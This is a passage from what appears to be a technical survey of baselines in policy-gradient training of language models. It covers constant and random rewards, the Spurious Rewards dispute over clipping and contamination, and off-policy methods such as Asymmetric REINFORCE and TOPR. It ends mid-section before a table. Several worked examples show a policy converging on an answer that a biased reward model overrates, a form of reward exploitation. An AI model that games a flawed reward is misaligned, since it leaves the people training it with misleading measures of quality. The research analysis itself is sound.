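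None of this changes the direction of the expected gradient. Uniform groups contribute zero, so the average over all groups is the average over mixed groups times the probability of a mixed group. The average over all groups is still (G−1)/G times the true gradient, as before. Each correct output to the hard prompt gets less credit, but correct outputs are about three times as common in mixed groups as overall. Giving hard prompts extra weight to compensate may speed up learning, but it changes how much each prompt counts and isn't needed to correct the gradient.

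How trainers handle uniform groups can matter more. Discarding them and drawing new prompts only increases the number of useful samples. But resampling the same prompt until a mixed group appears multiplies that prompt's average update by one over the probability of a mixed group, a factor of about three for the 5 percent prompt.

Resampling has a worse effect when the verifier is imperfect. On a prompt that the policy can't solve, a false-positive rate of 1 percent produces a mixed group of eight about 8 percent of the time. A trainer who keeps sampling until the outcomes differ will eventually get a mixed group, and every accepted output in it will be wrong.

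## Training on constant and random rewards

A reward carries no information about quality if every output earns the same amount, or if a coin toss decides the amount. Any progress under such a reward must come from somewhere else, which makes these rewards a useful control for training with a biased reward model. A constant reward also isolates the effect of leaving out the baseline. If r̄ is the policy's mean reward, the update without a baseline splits into

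r u(y) = (r − r̄) u(y) + r̄ u(y).

The term with r − r̄ is the update with the mean reward as the baseline. The rest is the update for a constant reward of r̄, so training without a baseline includes training on a constant reward.

### What a constant reward does to a policy

With a reward of 1 and no baseline, the expected gradient is E[u(y)], which is zero, but every update makes the sampled output more likely. For example, the policy in the first section gives answer A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. A step of size 1 raises the probability of A to 0.909 if the policy samples A and lowers it to 0.785 if it samples B. Because the policy samples A 90% of the time, the average probability of A after one update is 0.896, slightly below the original 0.9.

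Over many steps, the log-odds of A follow a random walk without drift. The steps shrink as the policy approaches certainty, so the policy spends most of its time nearly certain of one answer, usually the one it favoured at the start. But a policy that starts at 90 percent for A and takes small steps reaches 99 percent for A before 99 percent for B in only about 74 percent of runs. The policy commits to an answer as it does in the bandit experiments, although here there is nothing to learn from the rewards.

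A group mean baseline stops all of this, because every advantage is then exactly zero.

A random reward still produces updates after centring. If a coin toss decides each reward, all the outputs in a group of 16 get the same reward in only one of every 32,768 groups, on average. In the other groups, some outputs get positive advantages and some get negative ones, regardless of what they contain. Each output's advantage averages zero, with or without standardisation, so this is the J = 0 case, a useless verifier. Training makes a sampled output less likely as often as it makes it more likely, but the policy's parameters still change randomly.

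### Constant rewards in machine translation

Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, used a constant reward to test whether policy-gradient training improves translation because of its rewards. They applied one REINFORCE step, with a reward of 1, to each of 10,000 next-token distributions from a pretrained translation model with a vocabulary of 30,715 tokens. On average, the most likely token gained probability, and the entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its probability, fell from 2.9 to 2.85. They call this the peakiness effect.

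A zero expected gradient doesn't rule this out, because the steps are finite, as in the three-answer example. The direction of the average change depends on the shape of the distribution. If the most likely token has a probability of 0.3 and thousands of others each have a very small probability, a step of size 1 raises the most likely token's probability to 0.308 on average. By contrast, the average fell in the two-answer example.

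In a second simulation, the correct token received a reward of 2, the ten tokens that were initially most likely received 1, and all others received 0. The policy became almost deterministic within 100,000 steps, but the correct token became the most likely only if it had started as the second most likely.

Choshen and colleagues then trained a full German-English model with BLEU as the reward, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a reference translation. BLEU on the test set rose from 30.31 to 30.73. With a constant reward of 1, it rose to 30.72. When they subtracted a constant from the real reward to make its average zero, the model stopped learning. They found this telling because, under the split above, subtracting the mean removes the constant part of the update and leaves the informative part, which apparently contributed very little.

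In *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) repeated the test in two settings. In the first, they pretrained the model on the same kind of text they used for reward training (IWSLT14, a set of translated talks). In the second, the model had been pretrained on text from a different domain, so it had much more to learn. The table gives BLEU scores, averaged over three runs for each trained model.

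| Training | Same domain | New domain |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| BLEU reward, no baseline | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| BLEU reward, rescaled to between −0.5 and 0.5 | 34.30 | 23.50 |
| BLEU reward, running-average baseline | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| Minimum risk training, five samples per sentence | 34.68 | 27.08 |

Constant rewards made the translations worse at the usual learning rate and improved them by only 0.09 BLEU on average at a tenth of that rate. Informative rewards gained up to 4.5 BLEU in the new domain with policy gradients, using a baseline and a slightly lower sampling temperature. With minimum risk training, which compares several samples for each sentence, they gained up to 6.7 BLEU.

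Peakiness did not explain the gains either. In the new domain, the constant reward raised the average probability of the most likely token by 115 percent, more than any other method, but BLEU did not change.

The running-average baseline added almost 2 BLEU in the new domain. Kiegeland and Kreutzer attribute this to negative advantages, which push the policy away from poor samples. Training without a baseline also does this in expectation, since the expected update depends on each output's reward relative to the policy's mean reward. But they drew only one sample per sentence, and the constant part of a single-sample update can be much larger than the informative part. If sentence rewards averaged 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the constant part would supply 86 percent of the mean squared reward that multiplies u(y).

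The difference in domain explains much of the disagreement. Choshen and colleagues trained on data the model had seen in pretraining, where even real rewards gained only 0.42 BLEU, so a constant reward needed only a small gain to match them. Kiegeland and Kreutzer's same-domain gains were about as small.

This doesn't explain why a constant reward gained 0.41 BLEU in one study and nothing in the other. In Kiegeland and Kreutzer's same-domain runs, the constant reward raised the probability of the most likely token by only 1 percent, so those runs didn't test whether strong peaking would help there. The studies also used different data, reward calculations and learning rates. Peaking may well add a few tenths of a BLEU point for a model that is already nearly right, but it didn't adapt a model to a new domain.

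### Random rewards in mathematics

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues revived the peakiness dispute on a larger scale. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and replaced the correctness reward with increasingly poor substitutes. The table gives the percentage-point gain for each reward on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, from a starting accuracy of 49.4 percent.

| Reward | What earns a reward of 1 | Gain |
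|---|---|---|
| Correct | The right answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | The starting model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Incorrect label | A specific wrong answer that the model often gives | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer inside a box | 13.8 |

The incorrect labels are biased but still informative. The researchers suggest that many of the wrong answers are close to the right one, so matching them takes mostly sound reasoning, and that an output must at least contain a readable answer to earn the reward. The expected gradient can therefore favour useful features. This explanation doesn't apply to random rewards, which don't depend on the output. Their benefit also can't come from most of the rewarded answers being correct, because the group mean baseline means that most of the penalised answers would then be correct too.

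Changing the probability of the random reward had surprisingly little effect on the size of the accuracy gain. Accuracy rose by 15 to 20 points with probabilities of 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.001, though at different speeds, and did not change with a probability of 0. At 0.001, only about 1.6 percent of groups of 16 outputs contain a rewarded output, so nearly all groups contribute nothing to the update.

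Among other model families, OLMo models improved clearly only with correct rewards, and spurious rewards left most Llama models flat or made them worse. Even for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the result depended on the test. On the 2024 problems from AIME, a harder competition, random rewards raised the score by 10.2 points and correct rewards by 15.3. On the 2025 problems, written after the models' training data cutoff, the substitute rewards had effects ranging from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 4.5, and correct rewards did clearly better.

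Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to what they call code reasoning. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python in 65 percent of its answers, although it had no way to run it. Answers with code were right 60.9 percent of the time, and answers without code 28.0 percent. (One of the paper's tables gives 35.0 for the second figure, which doesn't fit the overall accuracy.) Training on random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6 percent. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, this shift would have raised overall accuracy to about 59 percent, which would account for roughly half of the observed gain.

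Interventions suggest that the code helps cause the gains. Making the model start every answer by saying it would use Python raised accuracy by 15.0 points without any training. The gain from rewarding the boxed format disappeared when the researchers rewarded it only in answers without Python. But training on incorrect labels raised accuracy on MATH-500 as much with the same restriction as without it, so code can't be the only useful habit that training brings out.

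### How clipping could favour likely outputs

Random rewards don't favour writing code, so something in the algorithm must, unless the gain was luck. Shao and colleagues propose clipping as the mechanism in the February 2026 revision of their paper. The abstract of the original June 2025 version left the exact mechanism to future work.

1. At the first gradient step on a batch, each token's ratio ρ of current to original probability is 1, so clipping does nothing.
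2. Over the next steps on the same batch, random advantages move the probabilities up and down. With the usual ε of 0.2, some ratios leave the band from 0.8 to 1.2.
3. Above 1.2, only the push from negative advantages remains, and below 0.8, only the push from positive ones.

Let μ be the average of the positive part of the advantage, which equals the average of the negative part here. The average coefficient on the gradient of ρ is then

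The value is +μ if ρ < 1 − ε, 0 if 1 − ε ≤ ρ ≤ 1 + ε, and −μ if ρ > 1 + ε.

Clipping therefore pulls a token's probability back towards the band from either side. Likely tokens benefit because the limits are multiples of the original probability, and a probability can't exceed 1. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with tokens at 0.85 and 0.5. The table adds two more tokens and shows how much each token's logit would have to change, with the other logits fixed, for its probability to reach each limit.

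| Original probability | Clipping band | Rise to the upper limit | Fall to the lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.008 to 0.012 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 0.80 | 0.64 to 0.96 | 1.79 | 0.81 |
| 0.85 | 0.68 to 1.02 | impossible | 0.98 |

If noise moves the logits up and down equally, likely tokens cross their lower clipping limit more often than their upper one, and clipping then pushes them back up. The reverse happens to rare tokens. Each new batch resets the limits around the current probabilities, so a small preference for likely tokens can accumulate. In Qwen2.5-Math, the likely tokens include those that begin a Python solution.

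Shao and colleagues tested this by removing clipping in three ways. They switched it off in the training code, or they limited each batch of answers to one gradient step, either by enlarging the mini-batches or by sampling fewer answers at a time. None of these runs reproduced the steady rise in code and accuracy within 650 steps. But the results varied greatly with the random seed, and some runs improved or declined by chance.

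### The case against clipping

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the experiment with the same model, data and main settings but got different results. Across several independent runs, accuracy often improved without clipping and could decline with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2 percent of tokens in any step.

They also derived a bound showing that, with their settings, the unclipped part of the training objective is on average at least 17 times as large as the correction from upper clipping. They conclude that clipping can't supply a meaningful learning signal.

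The bound is weaker evidence than the runs. It compares absolute sizes, but under random rewards the unclipped part averages zero, while a clipping bias would push in the same direction at every step. Noise from independent steps grows with the square root of the number of steps, while a steady push grows in proportion to that number. A push one-seventeenth the size of the noise at each step would therefore match the accumulated noise after about 17² = 289 steps, roughly the length of the original runs. A clipping bias that small could still matter, though the bound doesn't show that clipping produces one.

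When Chen and colleagues trained on random rewards, entropy rose without clipping and fell throughout training with it. They prove that without clipping, whether entropy rises or falls depends on the starting policy. For two possible answers and small steps, it falls on average if the likelier answer has a probability below 0.824 and rises if the probability is above that. Accuracy improved in some runs where entropy fell and in some where it rose, so a more peaked policy can't be the general explanation for the gains. Kiegeland and Kreutzer found much the same in translation.

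The two groups' runs used different software and prompts, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B is very sensitive to its prompt. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post by Shao and colleagues, putting irrelevant placeholder text in the prompt raised the model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt, nearly as much as 300 steps of training on random rewards did.

### Memorised problems and understated starting scores

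Wu and colleagues blame contamination, meaning that test problems and their solutions were in the model's training data. They gave each model the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6 percent of the problems and found the right answer for 53.6 percent. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8 and 2.4 percent. On a benchmark released in May 2025, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed none of the problems word for word and answered 2 percent correctly.

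This is strong evidence that the model had memorised much of the benchmark. To test whether memorisation caused the gains, the researchers generated new arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps, trained on 700 of each and tested on 300. Only correct rewards steadily improved performance. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains on the 5-step problems that mostly vanished on the 10-step ones, and rewarding only wrong answers quickly ruined performance.

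However, the new problems are also long calculations with decimal answers, unlike those in MATH-500, so the habits that help with competition problems may be useless on them. The model is also likely to get memorised problems right, so this test can't fully separate memory from ability.

Contamination and clipping are compatible explanations. Wu and colleagues accept that clipping favours likely tokens and argue that memorised answers are among them. If they are right, clipping is how training amplifies answers that the model memorised from contaminated data. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) searches for layers that switch the model from reasoning to recall. But it counts a question as leaked if the model answered it wrongly before training and correctly afterwards, which assumes part of what the paper sets out to show.

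Part of the gain may also come from a starting score that is too low. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat template, which formats each problem as a conversation, sharply lowers the untrained model's accuracy. Without it, the untrained model scored about as high as the model trained on spurious rewards. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raise a similar objection to several papers, including *Spurious Rewards*. They argue that training should at least beat putting a few worked examples in the prompt, which requires no weight updates.

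### Do stronger models gain more?

Chen and colleagues propose model strength, rather than clipping or contamination, as the explanation for gains from random rewards. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from a stronger reasoning model also improved when trained on random rewards. Without clipping, its MATH-500 accuracy rose from 65.6 to 76.6 percent within 100 steps, before its gradients exploded at around step 150. It also improved with clipping. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may also be contaminated, did not match these gains.

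So the effect isn't limited to Qwen models, and contamination isn't sufficient for it. But Chen and colleagues note that the distilled Llama's base model and its teacher both show contamination on MATH-500. So the Llama result can't show that the effect occurs without contamination.

Chen and colleagues' theory of model strength has a larger gap. Suppose n of the G outputs in a group are correct. With accurate rewards, the advantages of the correct outputs, before standardisation, add up to n(G − n)/G. With coin-toss rewards they add up to zero on average, so the expected loss of advantage is n(G − n)/G. For a group of 16, that is 4 if half of the outputs are correct and 1.75 if 14 are. Chen and colleagues attribute the benefit to strong models to this smaller loss.

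However, random rewards destroy the entire average signal in both cases, and a strong model loses less only because it had less left to learn. The formula is also symmetric, so a group with 2 correct outputs loses the same amount as one with 14. This can help explain why strong models' accuracy fluctuates less, but it doesn't push them towards correct answers.

On harder problems from past AIME exams, the distilled Llama and QwQ-32B, another strong reasoning model, improved steadily in the early epochs of training on random rewards, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy fluctuated without much improvement. This fits the idea that amplifying a model's habits helps when those habits are mostly right, but it doesn't identify what amplifies them when clipping is off.

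The dispute remains open as of October 2026. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, calls the mechanism contested and notes that the competing studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. Contamination and a low starting score probably explain much of the headline gain on MATH-500, because gains were much smaller on newer problems. It is less certain whether clipping reliably contributes, because the only direct tests disagree and single runs vary widely.

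### Checking whether a reward model contributed anything

The random reward is uninformative under all of these explanations, so a policy can improve by 20 points without any signal about quality. Improvement during training therefore isn't by itself evidence that a biased reward model was good enough. On MATH-500, a perfectly informative reward beat a random one by only 7.7 points. A reward model that raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by 21 points could look successful even if its scores contributed nothing to the gain.

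This affects much of the research on imperfect rewards. Gupta and Joshi count 46 studies that train a policy, and 44 of them use a Qwen model. The verifier corrections of Cai and colleagues, for example, relied partly on two Qwen2.5-Math models. Differences between their training runs may still come from the verifiers, but the verifiers may not have caused all of the gain over the untrained model.

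The remedy is a control run with an uninformative reward, which the conference summary of *Spurious Rewards* also recommends. Coin tosses only roughly match a reward model's continuous scores. A closer control would score each group of outputs as usual and then shuffle the scores within the group. This would preserve the group's mean, standard deviation and set of advantages, but remove the link between each output and its score. If training on the real scores gave better results than training on the shuffled ones, averaged over several seeds, the difference would have to come from that link.

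Comparing training on real scores with training on shuffled scores would measure only whether the real scores help on the chosen test, so the test has to be newer than the model and independent of the reward model. If a reward model biased towards long answers also graded the results, the real scores would easily beat the shuffled ones, because only the real scores would teach the policy to write long answers.

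## Baselines when the training samples come from another policy

The baseline cancels out of the expected gradient only when the samples come from the current policy, but trainers often reuse batches or generate outputs with an older copy of the model. Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025) point out in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* that scoring a fresh batch can take minutes or hours if it means running code or asking a person.

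Off-policy training means learning from another policy's samples. Unless the trainer corrects for the mismatch between the two policies, the baseline changes the expected update. It can then determine which policy training produces, even with tiny steps and unlimited samples.

### The term that no longer cancels

Let μ be the policy that produced the samples and π the policy being trained. The average update is

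E_μ[ (r − b) u(y) ] = E_μ[ r u(y) ] − b E_μ[ u(y) ]

where E_μ is an average over samples from μ. The factor next to b is

E_μ[ u(y) ] = Σ_y μ(y) ∇ log π(y) = ∇ E_μ[ log π(y) ].

If μ and π are the same, this is zero, as before. Otherwise it is the gradient of supervised fine-tuning on the sampling policy's outputs, which trains the policy to imitate them. Lowering the baseline by d therefore adds d times this gradient to the expected update, and raising it by d subtracts the same amount, which pushes the policy away from the sampling policy.

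When each answer has its own logit, the imitation term for answer k is μ(k) − π(k). Suppose the samples come from the starting policy in the three-answer example, which gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and training has since moved these to 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The imitation terms are then 0.2, −0.3 and 0.1, so lowering the baseline by 0.1 alters the expected changes for A, B and C by 0.02, −0.03 and 0.01. The term is zero at the first update on a fresh batch and grows as the current policy moves away from the one that produced the samples, but it stays small if training takes only a few small steps per batch.

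If the trainer multiplies each sample's update by the importance weight π(y)/μ(y), the average of u(y) becomes Σ π(y)u(y), which is zero, so the baseline cancels again. But the weight for a whole output is the product of one ratio per token, and it can have a very large variance. For example, if the ratios are independent and each has an average of 1 and a variance of 0.01, their product over 1,000 tokens has a variance of about 21,000.

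PPO and GRPO multiply each token's update by that token's own ratio instead of the product of the ratios for the whole output. A baseline that depends only on the prompt then cancels, because the weighted average of ∇ log π over the next token is zero at every position. The per-token ratio doesn't fully correct the reward term, since the rest of the output still comes from the older policy. Clipping breaks the baseline's cancellation because it drops some of the terms in the average. The baseline has its largest effects in methods that use no ratios.

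### The three answers with fixed samples

Suppose the trainer in the three-answer example keeps sampling from the starting policy and applies the average update in small steps, without importance weights. With the reward model's scores, which overrate B by 0.5, the logit of answer k changes at the rate

μ(k)(s(k) − b) − (s̄ − b) π(k)

where s̄ = 0.69 is the mean score under the sampling policy. The first term never changes. If b is below s̄, the second term holds each answer back more strongly as its probability grows, so the policy settles somewhere. When no answer scores below the baseline, it settles where π(k) is proportional to μ(k)(s(k) − b). A higher baseline gives some answers a negative weight and drives their probabilities to zero.

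The table gives the policy at which training ends, starting from the sampling policy.

| Baseline | A, B, C with biased scores | True expected reward of that policy | A, B, C with true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.58, 0.39, 0.03 | 0.623 | 0.74, 0.22, 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.58, 0.42, 0 | 0.632 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 0.65 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.600 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 0.68 | 0.2, 0.8, 0 | 0.480 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 0.69 (mean score) | 0, 1, 0 | 0.400 | 1, 0, 0 |

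A higher baseline makes the final policy sharper, whether the rewards are true or biased. With true rewards, any baseline of about 0.33 or more leaves only A. With biased scores, the mean score of the final policy keeps rising with the baseline, from 0.82 at b = 0 to 0.90 at b = 0.69. The true reward peaks at 0.637 when b = 0.1 and falls below its value before training, 0.54, when b exceeds about 0.674.

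On-policy training with the same scores and small steps would end at B regardless of the baseline. The low baselines do better here because the imitation term keeps the policy near the sampling policy, which produces A more often than B.

Even the sharpest of these policies doesn't necessarily concentrate on the answer with the highest score. At b = 0.69, the second term in the rate is zero, so throughout training the logits of A, B and C change by 0.055, 0.063 and −0.118 per unit of step size, the same as the expected on-policy changes at the start. The policy therefore concentrates on the answer with the largest product of sampling probability and advantage. If the reward model overrated B by 0.45 instead of 0.5, B would still have the highest score, but the policy would concentrate on A, whose product would be 0.0625 against 0.0525 for B.

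The differences in the table also take many steps to appear. With b = 0.69 and steps of size 1, the true reward rises to about 0.63 near step 20, and B overtakes A only after 64 steps. A trainer who draws new samples before then sees little of the baseline's effect in any one round.

### Asymmetric REINFORCE

Arnal and colleagues prove the general result for a policy with a separate logit for each output. Their method, Asymmetric REINFORCE (AsymRE), applies the plain policy-gradient update to another policy's samples, with an adjustable baseline V and no importance weights. Its behavior depends on whether V is above or below V^μ, the sampling policy's expected reward.

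- Below V^μ, the policy converges to max(0, μ(y)(r(y) − V) − τ) / (V^μ − V), where the constant τ makes the probabilities sum to one. This limit doesn't depend on the starting policy, and its expected reward is at least V^μ. The higher the baseline, the fewer outputs survive.
- At V^μ, only the output with the largest μ(y)(r(y) − V) survives (or several, if they tie).
- Above V^μ, the limit depends on where training starts.

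The last case arises because s̄ − b becomes negative, so the term that pushed down probable answers now pushes them up. In the three-answer example with biased scores and a baseline of 0.85, a policy that starts at the sampling probabilities ends at B. A policy that learns from the same samples but starts with 60 percent A, 30 percent B and 10 percent C ends at A.

A second theorem covers repeated rounds, in which the final policy of each round supplies the samples for the next. With a baseline below V^μ, no round lowers the expected reward. The policy eventually reaches the best output only if the baseline is below a threshold that depends on the first sampling policy. Above that threshold, an early round eliminates the best output, and later rounds never sample it. A very low baseline avoids this problem but makes training slow.

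The guarantee applies to whatever reward the trainer uses, even if that reward is biased. In the three-answer example with biased scores and a baseline of 0, the true reward rises for two rounds as C disappears and then falls. B becomes more common than A in the fifth round, and by the tenth the true reward is below its starting value. With a baseline of 0.5, it drops below that value in only five rounds. A low baseline therefore slows the damage from a biased reward model but doesn't prevent it when each round uses fresh samples.

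Arnal and colleagues illustrated the theorems on a bandit with 100 arms, with rewards drawn at random between 0 and 1. The sampling policy favoured some arms regardless of their reward and had an expected reward of 0.54. Within a single round, baselines closer to 0.54 gave better policies, with expected rewards up to about 0.89, while the best arm's reward was 0.999. Many arms kept some probability when the baseline was below 0.54, but only one did once it reached 0.54. Over 40 rounds of 500 steps each, runs with a baseline at or above the average never recovered from this loss of arms. Runs with a baseline just below the average, such as 0.525, also ended with a worse policy than runs with a baseline of 0.5 or less.

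The language-model experiments used the group mean plus a shift δV as the baseline. The models were two Llama models, with 8 and 3 billion parameters, and a Qwen model with 3 billion. They were trained on mathematics problems with groups of eight and a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The policy that supplied the samples was updated every 250 training steps, far less often than is usual.

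Training accuracy tended to improve as δV rose towards zero, and test accuracy showed a weaker version of the same trend. When δV was zero or higher, both collapsed, and they collapsed sooner at higher values. In a separate comparison with the 8-billion-parameter model, all seven runs at δV = 0 collapsed, while runs at −0.1 were more stable. Arnal and colleagues therefore suggest a shift of about −0.1, a twentieth of the gap between their rewards for correct and wrong answers. They also report that their method learned faster than GRPO on these stale samples and reached higher final accuracy, but say that firm conclusions need larger tests.

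The change at zero matches the theorem, but the collapse is worse than the theorem predicts. In the theorem, a policy with the mean as its baseline keeps one output per prompt, often a fairly good one, whereas the language models lost accuracy even on their training problems. Arnal and colleagues attribute this to lost diversity, which hurts a model that must answer many different prompts with the same parameters. All the rewards came from checking answers, so these runs don't directly test the effect of a biased reward model.

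Later papers write the shift with different signs. The original paper adds δV to the mean and recommends a negative value. Others subtract a positive number, which is equivalent. But *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) adds a positive δ to the mean and recommends 0.01, which would raise the baseline above the mean, into the region where the original paper's runs collapsed.

### Why failures from an old policy can wreck a model

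Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, offer another explanation for such collapses. They split the loss that the uncorrected update minimises into parts. Apart from a constant, it is

R⁺ KL(μ⁺ ‖ π) − R⁻ KL(μ⁻ ‖ π) − b KL(μ ‖ π).

KL measures how far the second distribution is from the first. The distribution μ⁺ is the sampling policy restricted to outputs with positive rewards and weighted by the size of the reward. μ⁻ is the same for negative rewards, and R⁺ and R⁻ are the total weights. The first part moves the trained policy π towards successful samples. The second moves it away from failures and has no lower limit, because the probability of a failed output under π can always be made smaller.

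With on-policy sampling, this push fades as failures become less likely, because the policy samples them less often. With fixed samples, the push stays at full strength because the same failures keep appearing in the data, however unlikely they have become under the policy. The third part is the imitation term again, which pulls the policy towards μ when b is negative and pushes it away when b is positive.

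In their experiments, uncorrected REINFORCE at first improved an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on grade-school problems, then collapsed. By the end, most of the model's solutions lacked the phrase that introduces the final answer, so the text itself had degenerated. Such a collapse fits the falling training accuracy in Arnal and colleagues' runs better than a loss of diversity does, though the two can occur together.

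*ASymPO* (2026) describes a related imbalance that arises when generation and training run at the same time. The advantages in a group sum to zero, but each multiplies the log-probability of its own output. Once the current policy has changed, outputs with positive and negative advantages can have log-probabilities of very different sizes, so their contributions to the loss no longer balance.

A baseline low enough to make every advantage non-negative would guarantee stability. With rewards of 1 and −1, that means a baseline of −1, which gives failures zero weight, so the policy learns nothing from them. TOPR, a method from Le Roux and colleagues, instead gives successes full weight and weights each failure by π(y)/μ(y), capped at 1. A failure's weight therefore shrinks towards zero as the policy becomes less likely to produce it.

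The baseline still matters in TOPR, because it sets the balance between successes and failures. With a baseline b, each success counts 1 − b and each failure 1 + b. If a fraction p of the samples is correct, the effective share of successes is

p(1 − b) / ( p(1 − b) + (1 − p)(1 + b) ).

Le Roux and colleagues trained on two sets of 50,000 samples, one with 10 percent correct answers and one with 50 percent, and varied the baseline. Test accuracy was highest in both cases when the effective share of successes was about 10 to 20 percent, and it dropped markedly above 50 percent.

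Setting the baseline to the mean reward, b = 2p − 1, always gives an effective share of 50 percent. The best baselines were therefore well above the mean. For the set with 50 percent correct answers, the mean is 0, and the formula gives best baselines between 0.6 and 0.8. For the other set, the mean is −0.8, and the best baselines are between about −0.4 and 0.

This seems to contradict Arnal and colleagues' advice to keep the baseline below the mean. Most of the difference comes from the importance weights on failures, which let the trainer emphasise failures without the policy diverging. Without those weights, a baseline above the mean keeps pushing the policy indefinitely. The right size and even the direction of a baseline shift depend on the rest of the update, so a value tuned for one method may be harmful in another.

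Ordinary importance weights on all samples performed as well as TOPR in the default setting. In a harder test, with 60 percent failures and a much looser limit on the size of the gradient, TOPR still improved the model, but with ordinary weights the share of bad solutions rose from 12 percent before training to 31 percent by the end. The reward was again the correctness of the final answer.

### When the best policy is a resting point

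In *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) study updates that multiply each output's advantage by a weight, with or without a KL penalty. They call an update consistent if its average is zero at the optimal policy, meaning that it leaves that policy unchanged on average. They prove that there are only two ways to achieve this.

The first is to use importance weights for whole outputs, at least at the optimum. The second is to include a KL penalty in the reward and use one particular baseline. Let π_ref be the reference model and β the strength of the penalty. The policy π* that maximises the penalised reward then satisfies

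r(y) − β log( π*(y) / π_ref(y) ) = V*

for every output y that the reference model can produce, with the same number V* each time. Better outputs earn more reward but pay a larger penalty, and at the optimum the two balance exactly. If the baseline equals V*, every advantage is zero, so the update vanishes no matter which policy supplied the samples. The mean penalised reward of a group automatically equals V* at that point, which makes it a valid choice.

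In the three-answer example, suppose the starting policy is the reference and β is 0.2. With true rewards, the optimal policy gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.91, 0.07 and 0.01, and V* is 0.68. For A, this value is the reward of 0.8 minus a penalty of 0.12 for becoming more likely. For B, it is the reward of 0.4 plus a bonus of 0.28 for becoming less likely. With the biased scores, the same method settles at 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01. The update is still consistent, but it preserves the optimum for the biased scores.

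GRPO resembles this second route but differs in its ratios, its standardisation and how it includes the KL term. The argument also depends on each action having a predictable result. This is true when a model appends tokens to a text, but generally not when an agent acts in an environment that responds randomly.

Cao and colleagues' test for consistency is strict enough that an update can fail it even when training reaches the optimum. With true rewards, a baseline of 0.5 and no KL penalty, the fixed-sample example ends at A, the best answer. But the average update there still changes the logits, by 0.11, −0.03 and −0.08, so it fails the test, although the change only makes the policy more certain of A. An inconsistent update may still work in a given case, but it isn't guaranteed to.

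Their second result concerns the baseline shift in Asymmetric REINFORCE, to which they add a KL penalty. Lowering the group mean baseline by δ adds δ times the imitation term, and they show that this acts as pessimism, a standard precaution in learning from fixed data. Under certain conditions, the training problem is equivalent to a game in which an adversary chooses a reward function that fits the observed rewards but is as unfavourable as possible to the trained policy relative to the sampling policy. The trained policy is then optimised against that reward function. Moving towards outputs that the samples barely cover gains it little, because the adversary can assign those outputs low rewards.

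With the shift, their guarantee no longer requires samples that cover every policy under consideration. The trained policy does almost as well as any policy that the samples cover well. The shift in the proof shrinks as the data grow and is about 0.004 for 10,000 prompts with eight outputs each. Arnal and colleagues' 0.1 came from experiments without a KL penalty, so the theorem doesn't justify that value.

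The pessimism covers outputs whose rewards are unknown, not rewards that are wrong. If the samples include many copies of B with a score of 0.9, the adversary must choose a reward function that fits those scores. The imitation term keeps the policy close to the sampling policy, so it can still help with an exploit that the sampling policy rarely uses, but it preserves one that the sampling policy already favours. Cao and colleagues' proofs assume the true reward, so both points are inferences from the formula.

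*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) had already described the lowered baseline in much the same way, as ordinary REINFORCE plus a regulariser that makes the policy imitate responses from an older version of itself. In this interpretation, choosing δ is much like choosing the strength of a KL penalty towards the sampling policy.

### Shifted baselines against alternatives

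*Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) proposes a different correction for stale samples and includes an independent comparison. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on the first attempt in one of the paper's off-policy settings.

| Benchmark | GRPO | Asymmetric REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|
| AMC 2023 | 63.3 | 58.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 23.1 | 22.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 18.5 | 14.2 |
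| MATH-500 | 70.2 | 79.2 |
| Olympiad | 40.4 | 43.8 |
| Minerva | 29.0 | 34.9 |
| GSM8K | 80.4 | 85.8 |
| Average | 46.4 | 48.4 |

The lowered baseline scores higher on average but lower on all three AMC and AIME sets. Those sets contain few problems, so chance affects their scores more. Still, this comparison supports the lowered baseline less than the one by Arnal and colleagues, where it clearly beat GRPO.

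A baseline can also shift by different amounts for different outputs to the same prompt. Zhou, Liu and Chen (2026), in *One Offset, Two Directions*, had the model propose several solution strategies for each problem, chose four and sampled eight solutions with each. The baseline for a solution is the mean of all 32 rewards plus λ times the difference between its strategy's mean and the overall mean (strategy minus overall). A positive λ, which they call Alignment, compares each solution more with others that use the same strategy. A negative λ, which they call Contrast, gives extra credit to solutions whose strategy earns above-average rewards.

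They trained two models and compared each with its λ = 0 version, using the same sampling. The table gives the average change over four competition benchmarks, in percentage points.

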